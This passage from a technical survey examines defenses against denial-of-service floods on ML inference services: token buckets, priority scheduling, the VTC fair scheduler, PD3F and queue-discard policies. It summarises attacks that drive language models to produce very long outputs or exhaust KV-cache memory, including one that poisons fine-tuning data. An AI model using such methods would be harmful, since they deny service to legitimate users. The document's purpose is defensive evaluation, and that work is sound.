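- Each client has its own token bucket, including authenticated clients.
- The cloud can hold 64 images, counting the one it is processing. It accepts images from unauthenticated clients only while it holds fewer than 32, so authenticated clients always have room that an outside flood cannot fill. Gu and colleagues call this protected capacity.
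- When the cloud finishes an image, it takes the next one from an authenticated client if any is waiting. This is strict priority. It does not interrupt an image that is already running.
- The operator can add the shared bucket for unauthenticated clients.

When the cloud refuses an image, the system returns the classification that the device made before contacting the cloud. This answer, called an edge fallback, requires no further computation, but on average it is about 34 percentage points less likely to be right than the cloud's.

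Edge fallback avoids silent data loss because every request gets an answer and the system records which images the cloud refused. The operator can then count the fallbacks or label them as less reliable. Fallback is possible only where the system already has an answer that took less compute, as in systems that try a small model first.

### Results under a Sybil flood

Gu and colleagues tested the defense in a simulated queue. They drew each image's processing time from measurements on an A100, so the simulated cloud could process about 36.5 images a second. The 25 legitimate clients, 12 of them authenticated, together sent about 11.5 images a second to the cloud.

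Twenty-five attackers sent another 25 images a second, which brought the load to almost exactly 1. In a concentrated flood, each attacker sent one image a second to the cloud from a single identity. In a Sybil flood, each attacker split that rate evenly across ten identities. Each configuration ran 12 times, for 3,000 simulated seconds. The last three columns of the table are for the Sybil flood, and the response times cover only images that the cloud accepted.

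| Defense | Authenticated p99, concentrated flood | Authenticated p99, Sybil flood | p99 of all legitimate users | Authenticated images refused | Unauthenticated legitimate images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,736 ms | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.84% | 0.8% |
| Bucket per client | 252 ms | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.78% | 1.8% |
| Protected capacity | 886 ms | 886 ms | 878 ms | 0.00% | 1.9% |
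| Strict priority | 77 ms | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.84% | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 75 ms | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 1.25% | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with shared bucket | 72 ms | 72 ms | 85 ms | 1.28% | 52.1% |

Separate buckets helped against the concentrated flood because each attacker sent one image a second and the bucket allowed only 0.69. They had almost no effect on the Sybil flood, where each identity sent 0.1 images a second. That is less than a quarter of what a legitimate client sends, so any limit low enough to affect the attackers would have hurt legitimate clients more.

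Protected capacity ensured that the cloud never refused an authenticated image, but those images still had to wait behind up to 32 others, which took about 0.9 seconds. Strict priority removed most of that wait. Authenticated clients used only about 15% of the cloud's capacity, so their images rarely waited for much more than the one already running. Unauthenticated users then waited longer, and the p99 latency of all legitimate users rose to 5.3 seconds, three times as long as with no defense. An operator who measured only authenticated users would have missed this increase.

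Without the shared bucket, Bounded Escalation kept responses fast for authenticated users and reduced the delay for unauthenticated users, but the unauthenticated users' p99 was still about 1.7 seconds. Only the shared bucket brought p99 down for both groups. The resulting p99 of 85 milliseconds is lower than the 166 milliseconds that Gu and colleagues measured with 50 legitimate clients and no attack or defense, because the bucket refused so many images that the cloud was less busy than usual.

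The refusal rate of 52.1% follows from the arrival rates. The 13 unauthenticated legitimate clients sent about 6 images a second and the attackers sent 25. The shared bucket admitted 14.95 of these 31 images a second, or 48%. It did not distinguish between the two groups, so it refused about half of the legitimate images as well as half of the attack images. Attack images still made up 59% of what the cloud processed, down from 68% with no defense, but the load fell from 1 to about 0.56.

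These refusals lowered the accuracy of answers to legitimate users from 89.7% to 85.5%. Gu and colleagues calculated this from each model's accuracy on clean images and did not measure it in a running system. The average understates the loss for unauthenticated users. The cloud refused only 1.28% of authenticated users' images, so those users lost very little accuracy, and accuracy for unauthenticated users must have fallen by about eight points.

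Dividing the shared bucket equally among identities would make this worse, because most of the identities belonged to the attacker. Each of the 263 unauthenticated identities would get about 0.057 images a second, which is more than half of what each Sybil identity sent but only about an eighth of what a legitimate client sent.

Bounded Escalation also has drawbacks when there is no attack. In ordinary traffic, it lowered p99 latency for authenticated users from 166 to 91 milliseconds but raised it to 260 milliseconds for unauthenticated users, and it refused about 1.2% of images from each group. The shared bucket added no refusals in this case because legitimate traffic was well below its limit.

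### Attackers who know the limits

Gu and colleagues then simulated attackers who knew the size and refill rate of every bucket. They used up to 2,500 identities, sent requests from each identity at just below or above its refill rate, or alternated between attacking and sending clean images to save up tokens. None of these strategies got around the defense. The p99 latency of authenticated users stayed below 90 milliseconds, and attack images never exceeded 59% of the cloud's work. The same group's adaptive attacks on preprocessing had succeeded almost every time, but knowing how a token bucket works doesn't help an attacker get more tokens from it.

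However, attackers in these tests sent at most about 25 images a second in total. A larger flood would not raise the number of images admitted, but it would take a larger share of the tokens. At 50 attack images a second, the shared bucket would receive about 56 images a second and refuse 73% of them, including 73% of those from legitimate unauthenticated users. An attacker could therefore use the limiter to deny most of these users the cloud model. They would still receive the device's less accurate answers, which is much better than an outage.

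### What priority adds to a shared bucket

Since the shared bucket provided most of the benefit to legitimate users as a whole, Gu and colleagues also tested it on its own, with no separate buckets, protected capacity or priority. The cloud processed images in order of arrival. Authenticated clients did not need tokens from the shared bucket under either policy. This comparison used the same Sybil flood but shorter runs, so the numbers differ slightly from those above.

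| Refill rate of shared bucket | Policy | Authenticated p99 | Unauthenticated p99 | Unauthenticated legitimate images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a second | Shared bucket alone | 77 ms | 63 ms | 74.2% |
| 8 a second | With Bounded Escalation | 69 ms | 76 ms | 74.4% |
| 14.95 a second | Shared bucket alone | 97 ms | 86 ms | 51.9% |
| 14.95 a second | With Bounded Escalation | 72 ms | 110 ms | 51.7% |
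| 32 a second | Shared bucket alone | 1,623 ms | 1,612 ms | 1.3% |
| 32 a second | With Bounded Escalation | 76 ms | 1,755 ms | 3.1% |

At 14.95 requests a second, the 99th-percentile latency for all legitimate users was 94 milliseconds with the shared bucket alone and 87 milliseconds with the full defense. Modeled accuracy was 85.6% and 85.5%, respectively. An operator who wanted only to keep the service responsive could use the shared bucket alone, which is much simpler, and lose almost nothing.

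Priority protects authenticated users when the shared bucket's rate is set too high. Operators will sometimes set it too high because they can't know in advance how large an attack will be or how much legitimate traffic will come with it. At 32 images a second, the bucket refused almost nothing, because unauthenticated clients were sending only about 31. Everyone's p99 latency rose to about 1.6 seconds with the bucket alone, but authenticated users' stayed at 76 milliseconds with Bounded Escalation.

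It also lets the operator choose a looser rate. At 26 a second, both policies refused about 16% of legitimate unauthenticated images, compared with 52% at the standard setting. The load would still have been about 0.86, so waits would have been longer, but without overload. Gu and colleagues set the standard rate by adding 30% to the normal traffic of all 25 legitimate clients, not by searching for the best setting, so the 52% refusal rate is specific to that choice.

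### Counting before or after the confidence gate

GateDrain's confidence gate decides which images go to the cloud. A limiter in front of the gate counts every request, including those the device answers itself. Bounded Escalation puts its limiter behind the gate, so it counts only the images that reach the cloud.

The difference matters because the attack increases the share of requests that the gate admits. Suppose 50 clients each send one request a second. Normally, 23 of those requests reach the cloud. If half the clients start sending attack images, that number rises to about 36.5, which is all the cloud can process. Gu and colleagues found that this raised p99 latency for legitimate users from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. The clients still send 50 requests a second in total, so a limiter in front of the gate has no increase to respond to.

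An operator could make a limiter in front of the gate safe by assuming that every request will reach the cloud, but it would then admit 36.5 requests a second and refuse the other 13.5 even without an attack. The device could have answered many of the refused requests without the cloud. Moving the limiter behind the gate avoids these unnecessary refusals. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary limiter in the same position would enforce the same bound, so the position matters more than the particular defense.

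Counting requests works well behind this gate because every image takes about the same time on the large model, so the amplification per item is close to 1. If the cloud ran a language model, one admitted request might take a second and another several minutes, and the number of requests would again be a poor measure of the work. Inside a pipeline, counting likewise works better in front of a license-plate reader, where each image crop takes nearly the same amount of compute, than at the camera, where any frame might contain 80 phantom cars.

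### How far the simulation carries over

The simulated cloud has one worker that processes one image at a time. Real services often process inputs in batches, which lets a GPU handle many more images a second, and many add machines automatically when the load rises. Gu and colleagues did not model batching, automatic scaling, or network delays. With batching, the cloud might absorb 25 attack images a second without noticeable delay, and an attacker would need a larger flood. With automatic scaling, users might notice nothing while the operator's bill grew. The bounds on admissions would still hold, since they depend only on counting tokens, but the response times would be different.

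How much the attack slows responses depends heavily on how busy the cloud already is. The attack raised p99 response time 1.6-fold when clients sent 30 requests a second and 2.7-fold when they sent 40. At 50, the increase ranged from about 5-fold to 20-fold, depending on how many images the queue could hold. At 60, the cloud also refused about 16.5% of legitimate images, so the response times of the accepted images understate the damage.

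The pattern of arrivals also affects latency. The main experiments assumed that requests arrive independently at random, and Gu and colleagues also tried three other patterns. The attack amplified p99 by 2.26-fold to 12.8-fold, depending on the pattern, and almost all of this variation came from differences in p99 without an attack. That ranged from 133 milliseconds, when clients sent at regular but staggered times, to 757 milliseconds, when they all sent at once. Under attack, p99 was always between 1.6 and 1.7 seconds. With Bounded Escalation and the shared bucket, the p99 of legitimate users was 100 milliseconds when requests arrived at random and 388 milliseconds when clients all sent at once. A bucket that limits the average rate still allows every client to use a token at the same instant.

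The protection for authenticated users assumes that attackers have no valid credentials. An attacker with a stolen account would have priority over every unauthenticated user, and only that account's bucket would limit how many images the attacker could send. At 0.69 images a second each, about 45 stolen accounts would use up the capacity that legitimate authenticated clients leave free.

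## Scheduling by cost on language-model servers

Limiting the number of requests does little to limit the work on a language-model server, and the work a request will take is unknown until its answer ends. A scheduler can instead keep a running total of the work done for each user and serve whoever has received the least. This doesn't reject requests or change the total work, but it can shift most of the waiting to the users who cause the most work.

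### What users of the same server share

A language model first processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the server stores intermediate results for every past token in GPU memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, instead of recomputing them at each step. A request's part of the cache grows by one token per decoding step, and the server frees it when the answer ends.

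Decoding one request at a time would leave most of a GPU idle, so servers decode many requests together in a batch. With continuous batching, the server removes finished requests after each step and adds waiting ones, so a short request can enter and finish while a long one in the same batch is still running.

Memory limits the size of the batch. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24-gigabyte GPU whose cache had room for 10,000 tokens. Requests in their test log averaged 136 input and 256 output tokens, so about 25 fit at once. If requests were ten times as long, only two or three would fit, and the server would produce fewer tokens per second. Long requests therefore raise the offered load both by adding work and by reducing the capacity C.

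A language-model server can measure the length of a prompt when it arrives, but it can't measure the length of the answer until it finishes generating it. Schedulers that divide a network link fairly among users usually need the size of each packet before they send it, so operators can't reuse them for language models without changes.

### How the Virtual Token Counter works

Sheng and colleagues' algorithm, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), handles the unknown output length by keeping a counter for each client and adding to it as the model produces tokens. In their tests, an input token added 1 unit and an output token added 2, following OpenAI's prices at the time. Output tokens count for more because the model has to generate them one after another.

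1. A new request joins the queue. If its client has no other request waiting, VTC may raise that client's counter, as explained below.
2. When the batch has room, VTC finds the client with the lowest counter among those with waiting requests, and admits that client's oldest request.
3. It immediately adds the cost of the prompt to the client's counter. It then repeats step 2 until the next request does not fit in memory.
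4. After every decoding step, it adds 2 units to a client's counter for each token that the client's requests have just produced.

Without the adjustment in step 1, a client that had been idle for an hour would return with a very low counter and could monopolize the server until its counter caught up with the others. VTC therefore raises a returning client's counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting. If nobody is waiting, it uses the counter of the last client to leave the queue. This prevents an attacker from saving up for a burst while idle, which a token bucket allows. VTC also never lowers a returning client's counter, so a client that has recently received a lot of service can't erase that by pausing.

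Suppose one user, S, sends requests with 100 input tokens and 50 output tokens, which count as 100 + 2 · 50 = 200 units of service each. Another user, L, sends prompts of the same length but gets answers of 950 tokens, so each request counts as 2,000 units. Both always have requests waiting. A server that alternated between their requests would give L ten-elevenths of its service. If the server instead uses VTC and runs one request at a time, both counters start at 0. Say L goes first. L's counter rises to 100 on admission and reaches 2,000 by the end of the answer. The server then runs S's requests until ten of them have brought S's counter to 2,000 as well. It completes ten short requests for every long one, and each user gets half the service.

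Batching makes the division less even. Suppose L reaches an idle server with a 10,000-token cache and sends many requests. The cache fits nine of them, at 1,050 tokens each. S arrives a moment later and must wait, because VTC does not interrupt running requests. The nine answers take 950 steps, or about 33 seconds at 35 milliseconds a step. During that time L receives 9 · 950 · 2 = 17,100 units of service and S receives none. S then has priority until it catches up, which takes the equivalent of about 85 short requests.

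### The bound on the service gap

Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart two such users can get. Let M be the number of tokens that fit in the running batch, and let U be the larger of two costs: the longest allowed prompt, and M output tokens. For any two clients that both have requests waiting throughout a period,

difference in service received ≤ 2U

The proof first bounds the gap between counters. VTC always admits a request from the client with the lowest counter, so admission can put that client ahead of the others by at most the cost of one prompt. Its running requests can then add at most the cost of M output tokens, because only M tokens fit in memory. The counters of waiting clients therefore never differ by more than U. The service a client receives during the period equals the rise in its counter, so if two counters are at most U apart at both the start and the end,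 the service the two clients receive differs by at most 2U.

With a 10,000-token cache and 2 units per output token, U is 20,000 and the bound is 40,000 units, equivalent to about 62 average requests from the test log. That's a lot for a user who sends a few requests an hour. But the bound stays the same however long the period lasts, whereas under first-come, first-served scheduling the gap keeps growing for as long as one client sends more than another. Sheng and colleagues constructed a case in which any scheduler that neither leaves memory idle nor interrupts requests allows a gap of at least half of VTC's bound.

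VTC can reduce the typical gap by counting a predicted answer length against the client when it admits a request, then correcting the count later. In a test with two overloading clients, the largest gap fell from 193 to 34, even though the predictions were off by up to 50%. The worst-case gap stays the same, and if the predictor relies on a client's recent requests, an attacker could mislead it by sending a few short ones first.

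Sheng and colleagues also compared VTC with per-minute request limits. They replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and treated the users of each of 27 models as one client. The service gap in the table is the total amount by which clients fell behind the best-served client, not counting service they did not request.

| Policy | Tokens processed per second | Largest service gap |
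|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 777 | 760 |
| VTC | 779 | 368 |
| 5 requests a minute per client | 340 | 144 |
| 20 requests a minute per client | 694 | 447 |
| 30 requests a minute per client | 747 | 694 |

The strictest limit had the smallest gap, but it refused so many requests that throughput fell by more than half. The loosest limit kept most of the throughput but was nearly as unfair as having no limit. VTC halved the gap without reducing throughput.

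### Total work and attackers with many accounts

VTC eventually runs every request it receives, so it does not reduce the offered load. In the running example, legitimate requests need 49.5% of the server's capacity. Suppose they come from 20 equally active accounts, and one more account sends all the attack inputs. Each legitimate account needs about 2.5% of the capacity, well below an equal share, so VTC keeps serving all 20 with only the bounded delays that batching causes. The attacker gets the remaining half of the capacity, and its backlog delays only its own requests. A rate limiter could not do nearly as well without refusing legitimate requests, but under VTC the server runs at full capacity all the time.

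The protection weakens if the attacker opens more accounts. If 80 of the 100 accounts belong to the attacker, each account gets 1% of the capacity, so the 20 legitimate accounts get 20% in total, about two-fifths of what they need. An attacker can also abandon an account whose counter has risen and open a new one, whose counter starts equal to the lowest in the queue.

The guarantee on waiting time also depends on the number of accounts. If a client has nothing waiting or running, VTC starts its next request within 2(n − 1)U/a seconds, where n is the number of clients and a is the server's lowest processing rate. If U is 20,000 and a is 1,000 units a second, each additional account adds 40 seconds to this limit, and 80 add about 53 minutes. Actual waits would usually be much shorter, but the operator could no longer guarantee a short wait.

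VTC also has a weighted version, in which a client with weight 2 receives twice the service of a client with weight 1. An operator could give new accounts a very small weight and raise it once they have a payment history. An attacker would then gain less by opening many accounts.

### Limits counted in tokens

In 2024, Sheng and colleagues reported that many commercial services, such as OpenAI's, limited each client's requests per minute. A provider can also limit text tokens per minute, which track the amount of computation more closely than request counts do. It can apply a limit on input tokens before any computation begins, because it already has the prompt.

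Output tokens are harder to limit because the provider has to decide whether to admit a request before it knows the length of the answer. One option is to reserve the maximum length on admission and return the unused part afterward. If the allowance is 60,000 output tokens a minute and answers can run to 4,000, a client can have only 15 requests in progress, even if its answers average 256 tokens. The other option is to count tokens against the allowance as the model produces them. A client could then start 100 requests before any of their output was counted, and they could produce 400,000 tokens, nearly seven times the allowance. The provider could make the client wait until its later allowance had covered the excess, but the server would already have done the work.

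A token limit puts an absolute cap on each account's work, while VTC only equalizes work between accounts. But a token limit, like a request limit, can reject requests while the hardware is idle.

### PD3F: reputation and early endings

VTC treats a customer who needs long answers the same as an attacker who provokes them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, proposed a defense meant to distinguish the two. After each request finishes, PD3F calculates two scores. One compares the request's running time, peak GPU utilization and answer length with the average for ordinary requests. The other measures how closely its overall profile, including prompt length and peak memory, resembles that average. PD3F classifies a request as an attack if both scores fall outside the normal range.

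The server keeps a separate queue and a reputation for each user, and takes the next request from the user with the highest reputation. Requests with normal scores raise a user's reputation, and suspected attacks lower it in proportion to the resources they used. Users who have waited a long time gradually regain reputation.

Reputation also sets a soft limit on the length of the answers a user receives. The limit equals the system's maximum at the starting reputation and drops steadily to twice the average answer length as reputation falls to zero. Once an answer passes the limit, the server increases the probability of the end marker, so the model tends to finish on its own instead of being cut off mid-word.

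Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six open models with three attacks. AutoDoS uses readable prompts that lead to very long answers, GCG-DoS uses optimized strings that look like gibberish, and P-DoS plants an example in the fine-tuning data that makes the model ignore normal answer lengths. Ten ordinary users sent five requests each, mostly exam-style questions with short answers. The reported throughput implies that 10 of the 60 requests were attacks. Answers could run to 4,096 tokens, and the server processed one request at a time.

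The abstract claims an improvement in users' access capacity of up to 500%, measured as the rate at which the server completed ordinary requests under AutoDoS, compared with first-come, first-served scheduling. The improvement over round-robin scheduling, which takes one request from each user in turn, was about 200%. Much of the benefit came from ending answers early. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model under AutoDoS, processing all the requests took about 19 hours without this step and 5 with it.

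Running one request at a time makes the attack look worse than it would on most servers, because a single long answer blocks every other request. Zhang and colleagues chose this setting to maximize the defense's effect, and they did not report results with continuous batching. Even without an attack, PD3F increased the time Llama 70B took to answer the same 50 ordinary requests by 67%, from 4,750 to 7,916 seconds. On the other five models, the time ranged from 20% less to 5% more. Zhang and colleagues say that PD3F preserved normal performance, but this holds only for those five models.

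The scores also come too late to stop an account's first attack. PD3F can't score a request until it has finished, and a new account starts with the full answer limit, so an attacker who used each account once would never be penalized. An attacker with a single account could send short, ordinary requests between attacks to rebuild its reputation. Zhang and colleagues tested neither strategy.

### Long answers and full memory

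In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much long answers delay other users when the server uses continuous batching. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used open-source server, in batches of 16. Between half and three-quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Ordinary users waited only 3–5.7% longer for the first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

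Continuous batching explains the small effect. A very long answer occupies one of the 16 places in the batch, but the other places keep opening up as short answers finish. As long as memory is available and the server is not near capacity, the length of the attacker's answer barely affects how soon other requests start. Later tokens slow down slightly because the attack enlarges the KV cache, which the GPU has to read in full at every step.

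This changes when the cache fills up. By default, vLLM serves requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, the smaller ones behind it wait too. The server may also have to remove a running request from memory and recompute its stored data later. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that puts pressure on this shared memory and compared it with existing attacks that only lengthen answers. The table gives ordinary users' average wait for the first token, in seconds.

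| Traffic | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Memory-pressure attack | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |

The memory-pressure attack caused by far the longest delays on two of the three models. On the third, ExtendAttack, which provokes long chains of reasoning, did more damage without targeting memory. The claim in the paper's abstract that attacks based on long answers are "largely ineffective" is therefore too strong. The counts of removed requests suggest that long answers harm other users mainly by filling the cache. Engorgio never forced the server to remove a request from memory and caused almost no delay, while every other attack forced removals and caused delays. This also matches the ThinkTrap test, where a server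 began to fail once it ran out of GPU memory.

The results depend on the server software and the number of GPUs. On SGLang, another open-source server, even Engorgio made users of the Gemma model wait more than three minutes. Wang and colleagues attribute SGLang's greater vulnerability to the cache space it reserves in advance for future tokens, which makes the cache fill sooner. With eight GPUs instead of two, an attack of the same strength no longer had a serious effect.

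### What a token counter misses about memory

A scheduler that counts tokens does not measure how long each one stays in memory. Leaving prompts aside, VTC counts a 1,000-token answer the same as ten 100-token answers, but the long answer uses ten times as much memory over time. It holds an average of 500 tokens in the cache for 1,000 steps, or 500,000 token-steps. Each short answer holds an average of 50 tokens for 100 steps, so all ten together use 50,000 token-steps.

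Measurements by Sheng and colleagues support this. They timed requests of different lengths with the memory full and fitted a cost formula in which the largest term for long answers grows with the square of the answer's length. The formula weights a 1,000-token answer to a 100-token prompt about 36 times as heavily as a 100-token answer to the same prompt. The simple formula, which counts 1 unit per prompt token and 2 per answer token, gives a ratio of only 7. VTC works with either formula, so an operator can correct the weights without changing the algorithm.

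Measuring clients' use more accurately would still not free any memory. VTC counts running requests against their client but cannot interrupt them. It also stops admitting requests when the next one in its order doesn't fit in memory, even if a smaller one behind it would. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting small requests skip ahead, scheduling fairly between users, and capping the cache memory each customer can hold. Skipping ahead could leave users with long documents waiting indefinitely. A memory cap would be the most direct remedy, and according to Sheng and colleagues it would also tighten VTC's bound, but it can leave memory idle while requests wait.

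*Equinox* (2025) argues that no single token count can measure fairness, because users care about response times while operators care about how well they use the hardware. Its scheduler keeps a separate counter for each and uses predictions to balance them, so its results depend on how well it can predict a request's cost. According to *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (2026), vLLM and SGLang both treat the cache as one pool and have no setting for dividing it fairly between classes of users.

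*Token Latency Fairness* (2026) gives each client a fair share of the cache, for example an equal one, and protects part of that share for clients that stay within it. The scheduler estimates how many blocks of cached data it could restore within a set delay and protects the rest of the share. If a client's share is 1,000 blocks and the server could restore 300 in time, the scheduler protects 700. When memory runs short, it removes the blocks that have gone unused the longest, but skips any whose removal would take a client below its protected amount. This prevents a client that fills the cache from pushing out everything that belongs to the others. With equal shares, however, an attacker who opens nine accounts alongside a single legitimate user reduces that user's share to a tenth of the cache.

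## Bounding queues by discarding work

Schedulers such as VTC determine whose requests wait, but the queue still grows whenever requests arrive faster than the system can serve them. An operator can limit the queue's length, but the system then needs a rule for requests that arrive when the queue is full. Most such rules discard work.

### Four ways to handle a full queue

Backpressure makes the sender wait until the queue has space. The queue loses nothing, but the sender stops working while it waits and its own input queue may fill up, so the delay spreads back toward the source. A program that reads stored videos can slow down, but a roadside camera can't pause the traffic, so frames are lost at the camera before the detector does any work on them. One full queue can also hold up unrelated items. For example, while the detector waits to add a car to a full queue, it can't find pedestrians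 for the face recognizer.

Refusing the newest item when the queue is full keeps everything already waiting. The sender can learn of the refusal at once and try elsewhere. In a long overload, however, each accepted item joins the back of an almost full queue, so nearly every result is delayed by close to the maximum time.

Discarding the oldest item makes room for the newest, which suits live video because a recent frame is usually more useful than an old one. It also shortens the wait for the items that survive. In an overload, the queue moves forward as fast as items arrive, because each new item either takes a place the server has just freed or pushes out the item at the front. At a load of 5.5, the queue moves 5.5 times as fast as it would if only the server removed items. The queue still loses as many items as before, and the lost items wait without being served.

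A system can also remove items that can no longer meet their deadline, wherever they are in the queue, which leaves the server more time for those it can still finish. If its time estimates are right, it loses only results that would have come too late to use. In their survey, Gu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that perceives a pedestrian one second late, which may be no better than missing the pedestrian. But the operator has to know the deadline, and a batch job or a chatbot may not have a clear one.

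### How much a full queue loses

The standard formula describes a queue with one server and room for K items, counting the one in progress. Items arrive independently at random, processing times vary at random, and a full queue refuses the newest item. If ρ is the offered load, the queue refuses this share of items:

P = (1 − ρ) · ρ^K / (1 − ρ^(K+1))

Over a long period, the queue grows from n items to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n. While the server is busy, arrivals are ρ times as frequent as completions, so the queue spends ρ times as long with n + 1 items as with n. The times it spends with 0, 1, 2 and up to K items are therefore in the ratio 1 : ρ : ρ² : … : ρ^K. Dividing the last term by the sum of all the terms gives the share of time the queue is full. Because items arrive at random, this is also P, the share of items that find the queue full. When ρ is 1, all the terms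 are equal and P is 1/(K + 1).

When ρ is well above 1, ρ^K soon becomes very large and the formula approaches

P ≈ 1 − 1/ρ

The server can do only 1/ρ of the work that arrives, so the system loses the rest. The next table gives the loss and the longest delay for four queue sizes. The delays assume that each item takes 27.4 milliseconds, the time GateDrain's cloud model takes to process an image.

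| Places (K) | Loss at load 0.9 | Loss at load 1 | Loss at load 1.2 | Loss at load 5.5 | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 27.9% | 81.8% | 0.11 s |
| 16 | 2.2% | 5.9% | 17.5% | 81.8% | 0.44 s |
| 64 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 16.7% | 81.8% | 1.75 s |
| 256 | 0.00% | 0.4% | 16.7% | 81.8% | 7.01 s |

Below a load of 1, extra places in the queue absorb short bursts and prevent most losses. In an overload, they soon stop reducing losses and only add delay. The running example has a load of about 5.5, so if its work came in equal-sized items, the service would lose about 82% of them whatever the size of the queue.

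A bounded queue that discards whole requests refuses attack and ordinary requests at about the same rate, even though attack inputs cause 1,000 times as much work, because it refuses requests regardless of their content. It would refuse as many requests as a rate limiter set to hold the load at 1, but it adjusts by itself. It stops refusing requests soon after the attack ends, and the operator doesn't have to guess the right rate in advance.

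In GateDrain's simulation, when clients sent 60 requests a second and half were attacks, the load on the cloud was 1.2. The formula predicts a loss of 16.7% at that load, and Gu and colleagues measured 16.4–16.6% for legitimate images. At a load of 1, with 64 places, the formula predicts 1.5%, but the simulated cloud refused only about 0.8%. The difference probably arises because the formula assumes widely varying processing times, while the images all took about the same time.

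### How long an accepted item can take

If the server takes items in order of arrival, an accepted item has at most K − 1 others ahead of it. With s seconds of processing per item,

longest time from arrival to result ≈ K · s

For GateDrain's 64 places, the bound is 64 · 27.4 milliseconds, or 1.754 seconds. The measured p99 latency leveled off at 1.755–1.758 seconds once attackers made up 60% or more of the clients, and further attack traffic led to more refusals instead. When Gu and colleagues let unauthenticated clients fill only 32 places, the bound was 0.877 seconds and the measured p99 was 0.878–0.886 seconds. The p99 under attack hardly depended on the pattern of arrivals because the queue was nearly full in every case.

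The number of places in the queue can therefore determine how severe an attack appears. GateDrain's results at 50 requests a second range from 5-fold to 20-fold because the queue had 32, 64 or 128 places. Four times as many places allow four times the delay, but the p99 without an attack stays about the same because the queue rarely gets that long. An operator can choose the number of places by dividing the longest acceptable delay by the time each item takes. For a delay of half a second at 27.4 milliseconds an item, the queue should have 18 places.

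This delay bound depends on the order of service. With strict priority, the p99 across all legitimate users was 5.3 seconds, three times the bound, because authenticated images kept overtaking the others.

The bound also depends on a limit to the work in each item. In the running example, an ordinary request takes 10 milliseconds and an attack input takes 10 seconds. Sixty-four ordinary requests would keep the service busy for 0.64 seconds, and 64 attack inputs would keep it busy for almost 11 minutes. The bound is K times the largest work per item, and neither a queue nor a token bucket limits the work per item. Limiting the queue's size in bytes would not help, because attack inputs are no larger than ordinary ones.

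### Whether the loss falls on legitimate items

The formula gives the total loss, but the damage depends on which items the queue discards. Suppose a license-plate reader can process 100 image crops a second and its queue holds 20. A camera sends ten frames a second with two real cars in each, and an attacker adds 160 phantom cars a second.

If all 160 phantoms are in one frame, the queue fills and rejects most of them. When the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later, the reader has freed ten places, so both real cars fit. The queue rejects 79% of all crops but at most 10% of the real cars, which are the two in the attacked frame.

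The attacker can do more harm with the same number of phantoms by adding 16 to every frame. Each frame then brings 18 crops, but the reader has freed only ten places since the last one, so the queue drops eight crops, or 44%. If the crops arrive in random order, the system loses 44% of the real cars too. But detectors usually list their boxes in order of confidence, and an attack can make the detector more confident about the phantoms than about the real cars. The real cars then come last in every frame, and the queue drops all of them.

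A queue that discarded the oldest crops would keep these real cars, because the end of each frame's list is always the newest part of the queue. It would lose crops from the middle of the list instead. An attacker could try to move the real cars there by giving some phantoms more confidence than the real cars and others less. Choosing a different policy therefore protects the real cars only until the attacker adapts.

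Separate queues offer stronger protection. If each camera has its own queue and the reader takes turns between them, phantoms from one camera cannot push out cars from another. The attacked camera still loses real cars because they share a queue with its phantoms. On a public service, a Sybil attacker would also get a queue for each account. The operator can instead reserve some queue places for verified clients, as Bounded Escalation does.

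### Discarding requests early in a pipeline

In a pipeline of models, a request may pass through several before the system finds that it will miss its deadline. Discarding it then wastes the earlier work. *PARD* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 57–97% of the requests that one existing policy discarded were already in the second half of the pipeline.

In one test, that policy at one point discarded more than 95% of requests, although the arrival rate had only doubled. A system that had been keeping up would have needed to discard about half at most. The policy discarded so many because it served requests in order of arrival. They used up most of their time waiting for the first models and expired before the last ones could finish, so the system spent much of its capacity on results that nobody could use.

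PARD estimates when each request will finish before letting it into a batch at any model. It adds three parts:

- the time since the client sent the request
- the wait for the current batch to start and the time that batch will take
- the expected time in all later models, based on recent queueing delays and on running times measured in advance

If the total exceeds the deadline, PARD discards the request immediately. The hardest part to estimate is how long a request will wait for later batches to start. The wait is almost zero if the request joins a batch just before it starts, but lasts a full batch if the request has just missed one. PARD samples recent waits and uses the 10th percentile, a fairly low value. Assuming no wait reduced goodput, the number of requests completed in time per second, by 6.8%, and assuming the longest possible wait reduced it by 6.5%.

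PARD also changes the order in which it serves requests. When a model is overloaded, PARD first serves the requests with the most time left, because they are the most likely to get through the remaining models. When the model is keeping up, PARD first serves those with the least time left, which can still finish if they go first. To avoid switching with every fluctuation, PARD changes the order only when the load is clearly above or below 1.

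Zhao and colleagues ran PARD on 64 GPUs with pipelines of three to five models. One pipeline monitored traffic with an object detector, a face recognizer and a text reader, and had to finish within 400 milliseconds. Requests followed traffic recorded from Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. PARD's goodput was 16–176% higher than that of two existing systems, and it reduced the GPU time wasted on requests that were later discarded by a factor of 1.5 to 62. The goodput figures cover only periods in which some loss was unavoidable. Over the full recordings, PARD discarded 0.12–3.6% of requests on average, so the gain over a whole day would be much smaller. In the test most like an attack, which sent more requests than the hardware could process, goodput was 12–133% higher than with the alternatives.

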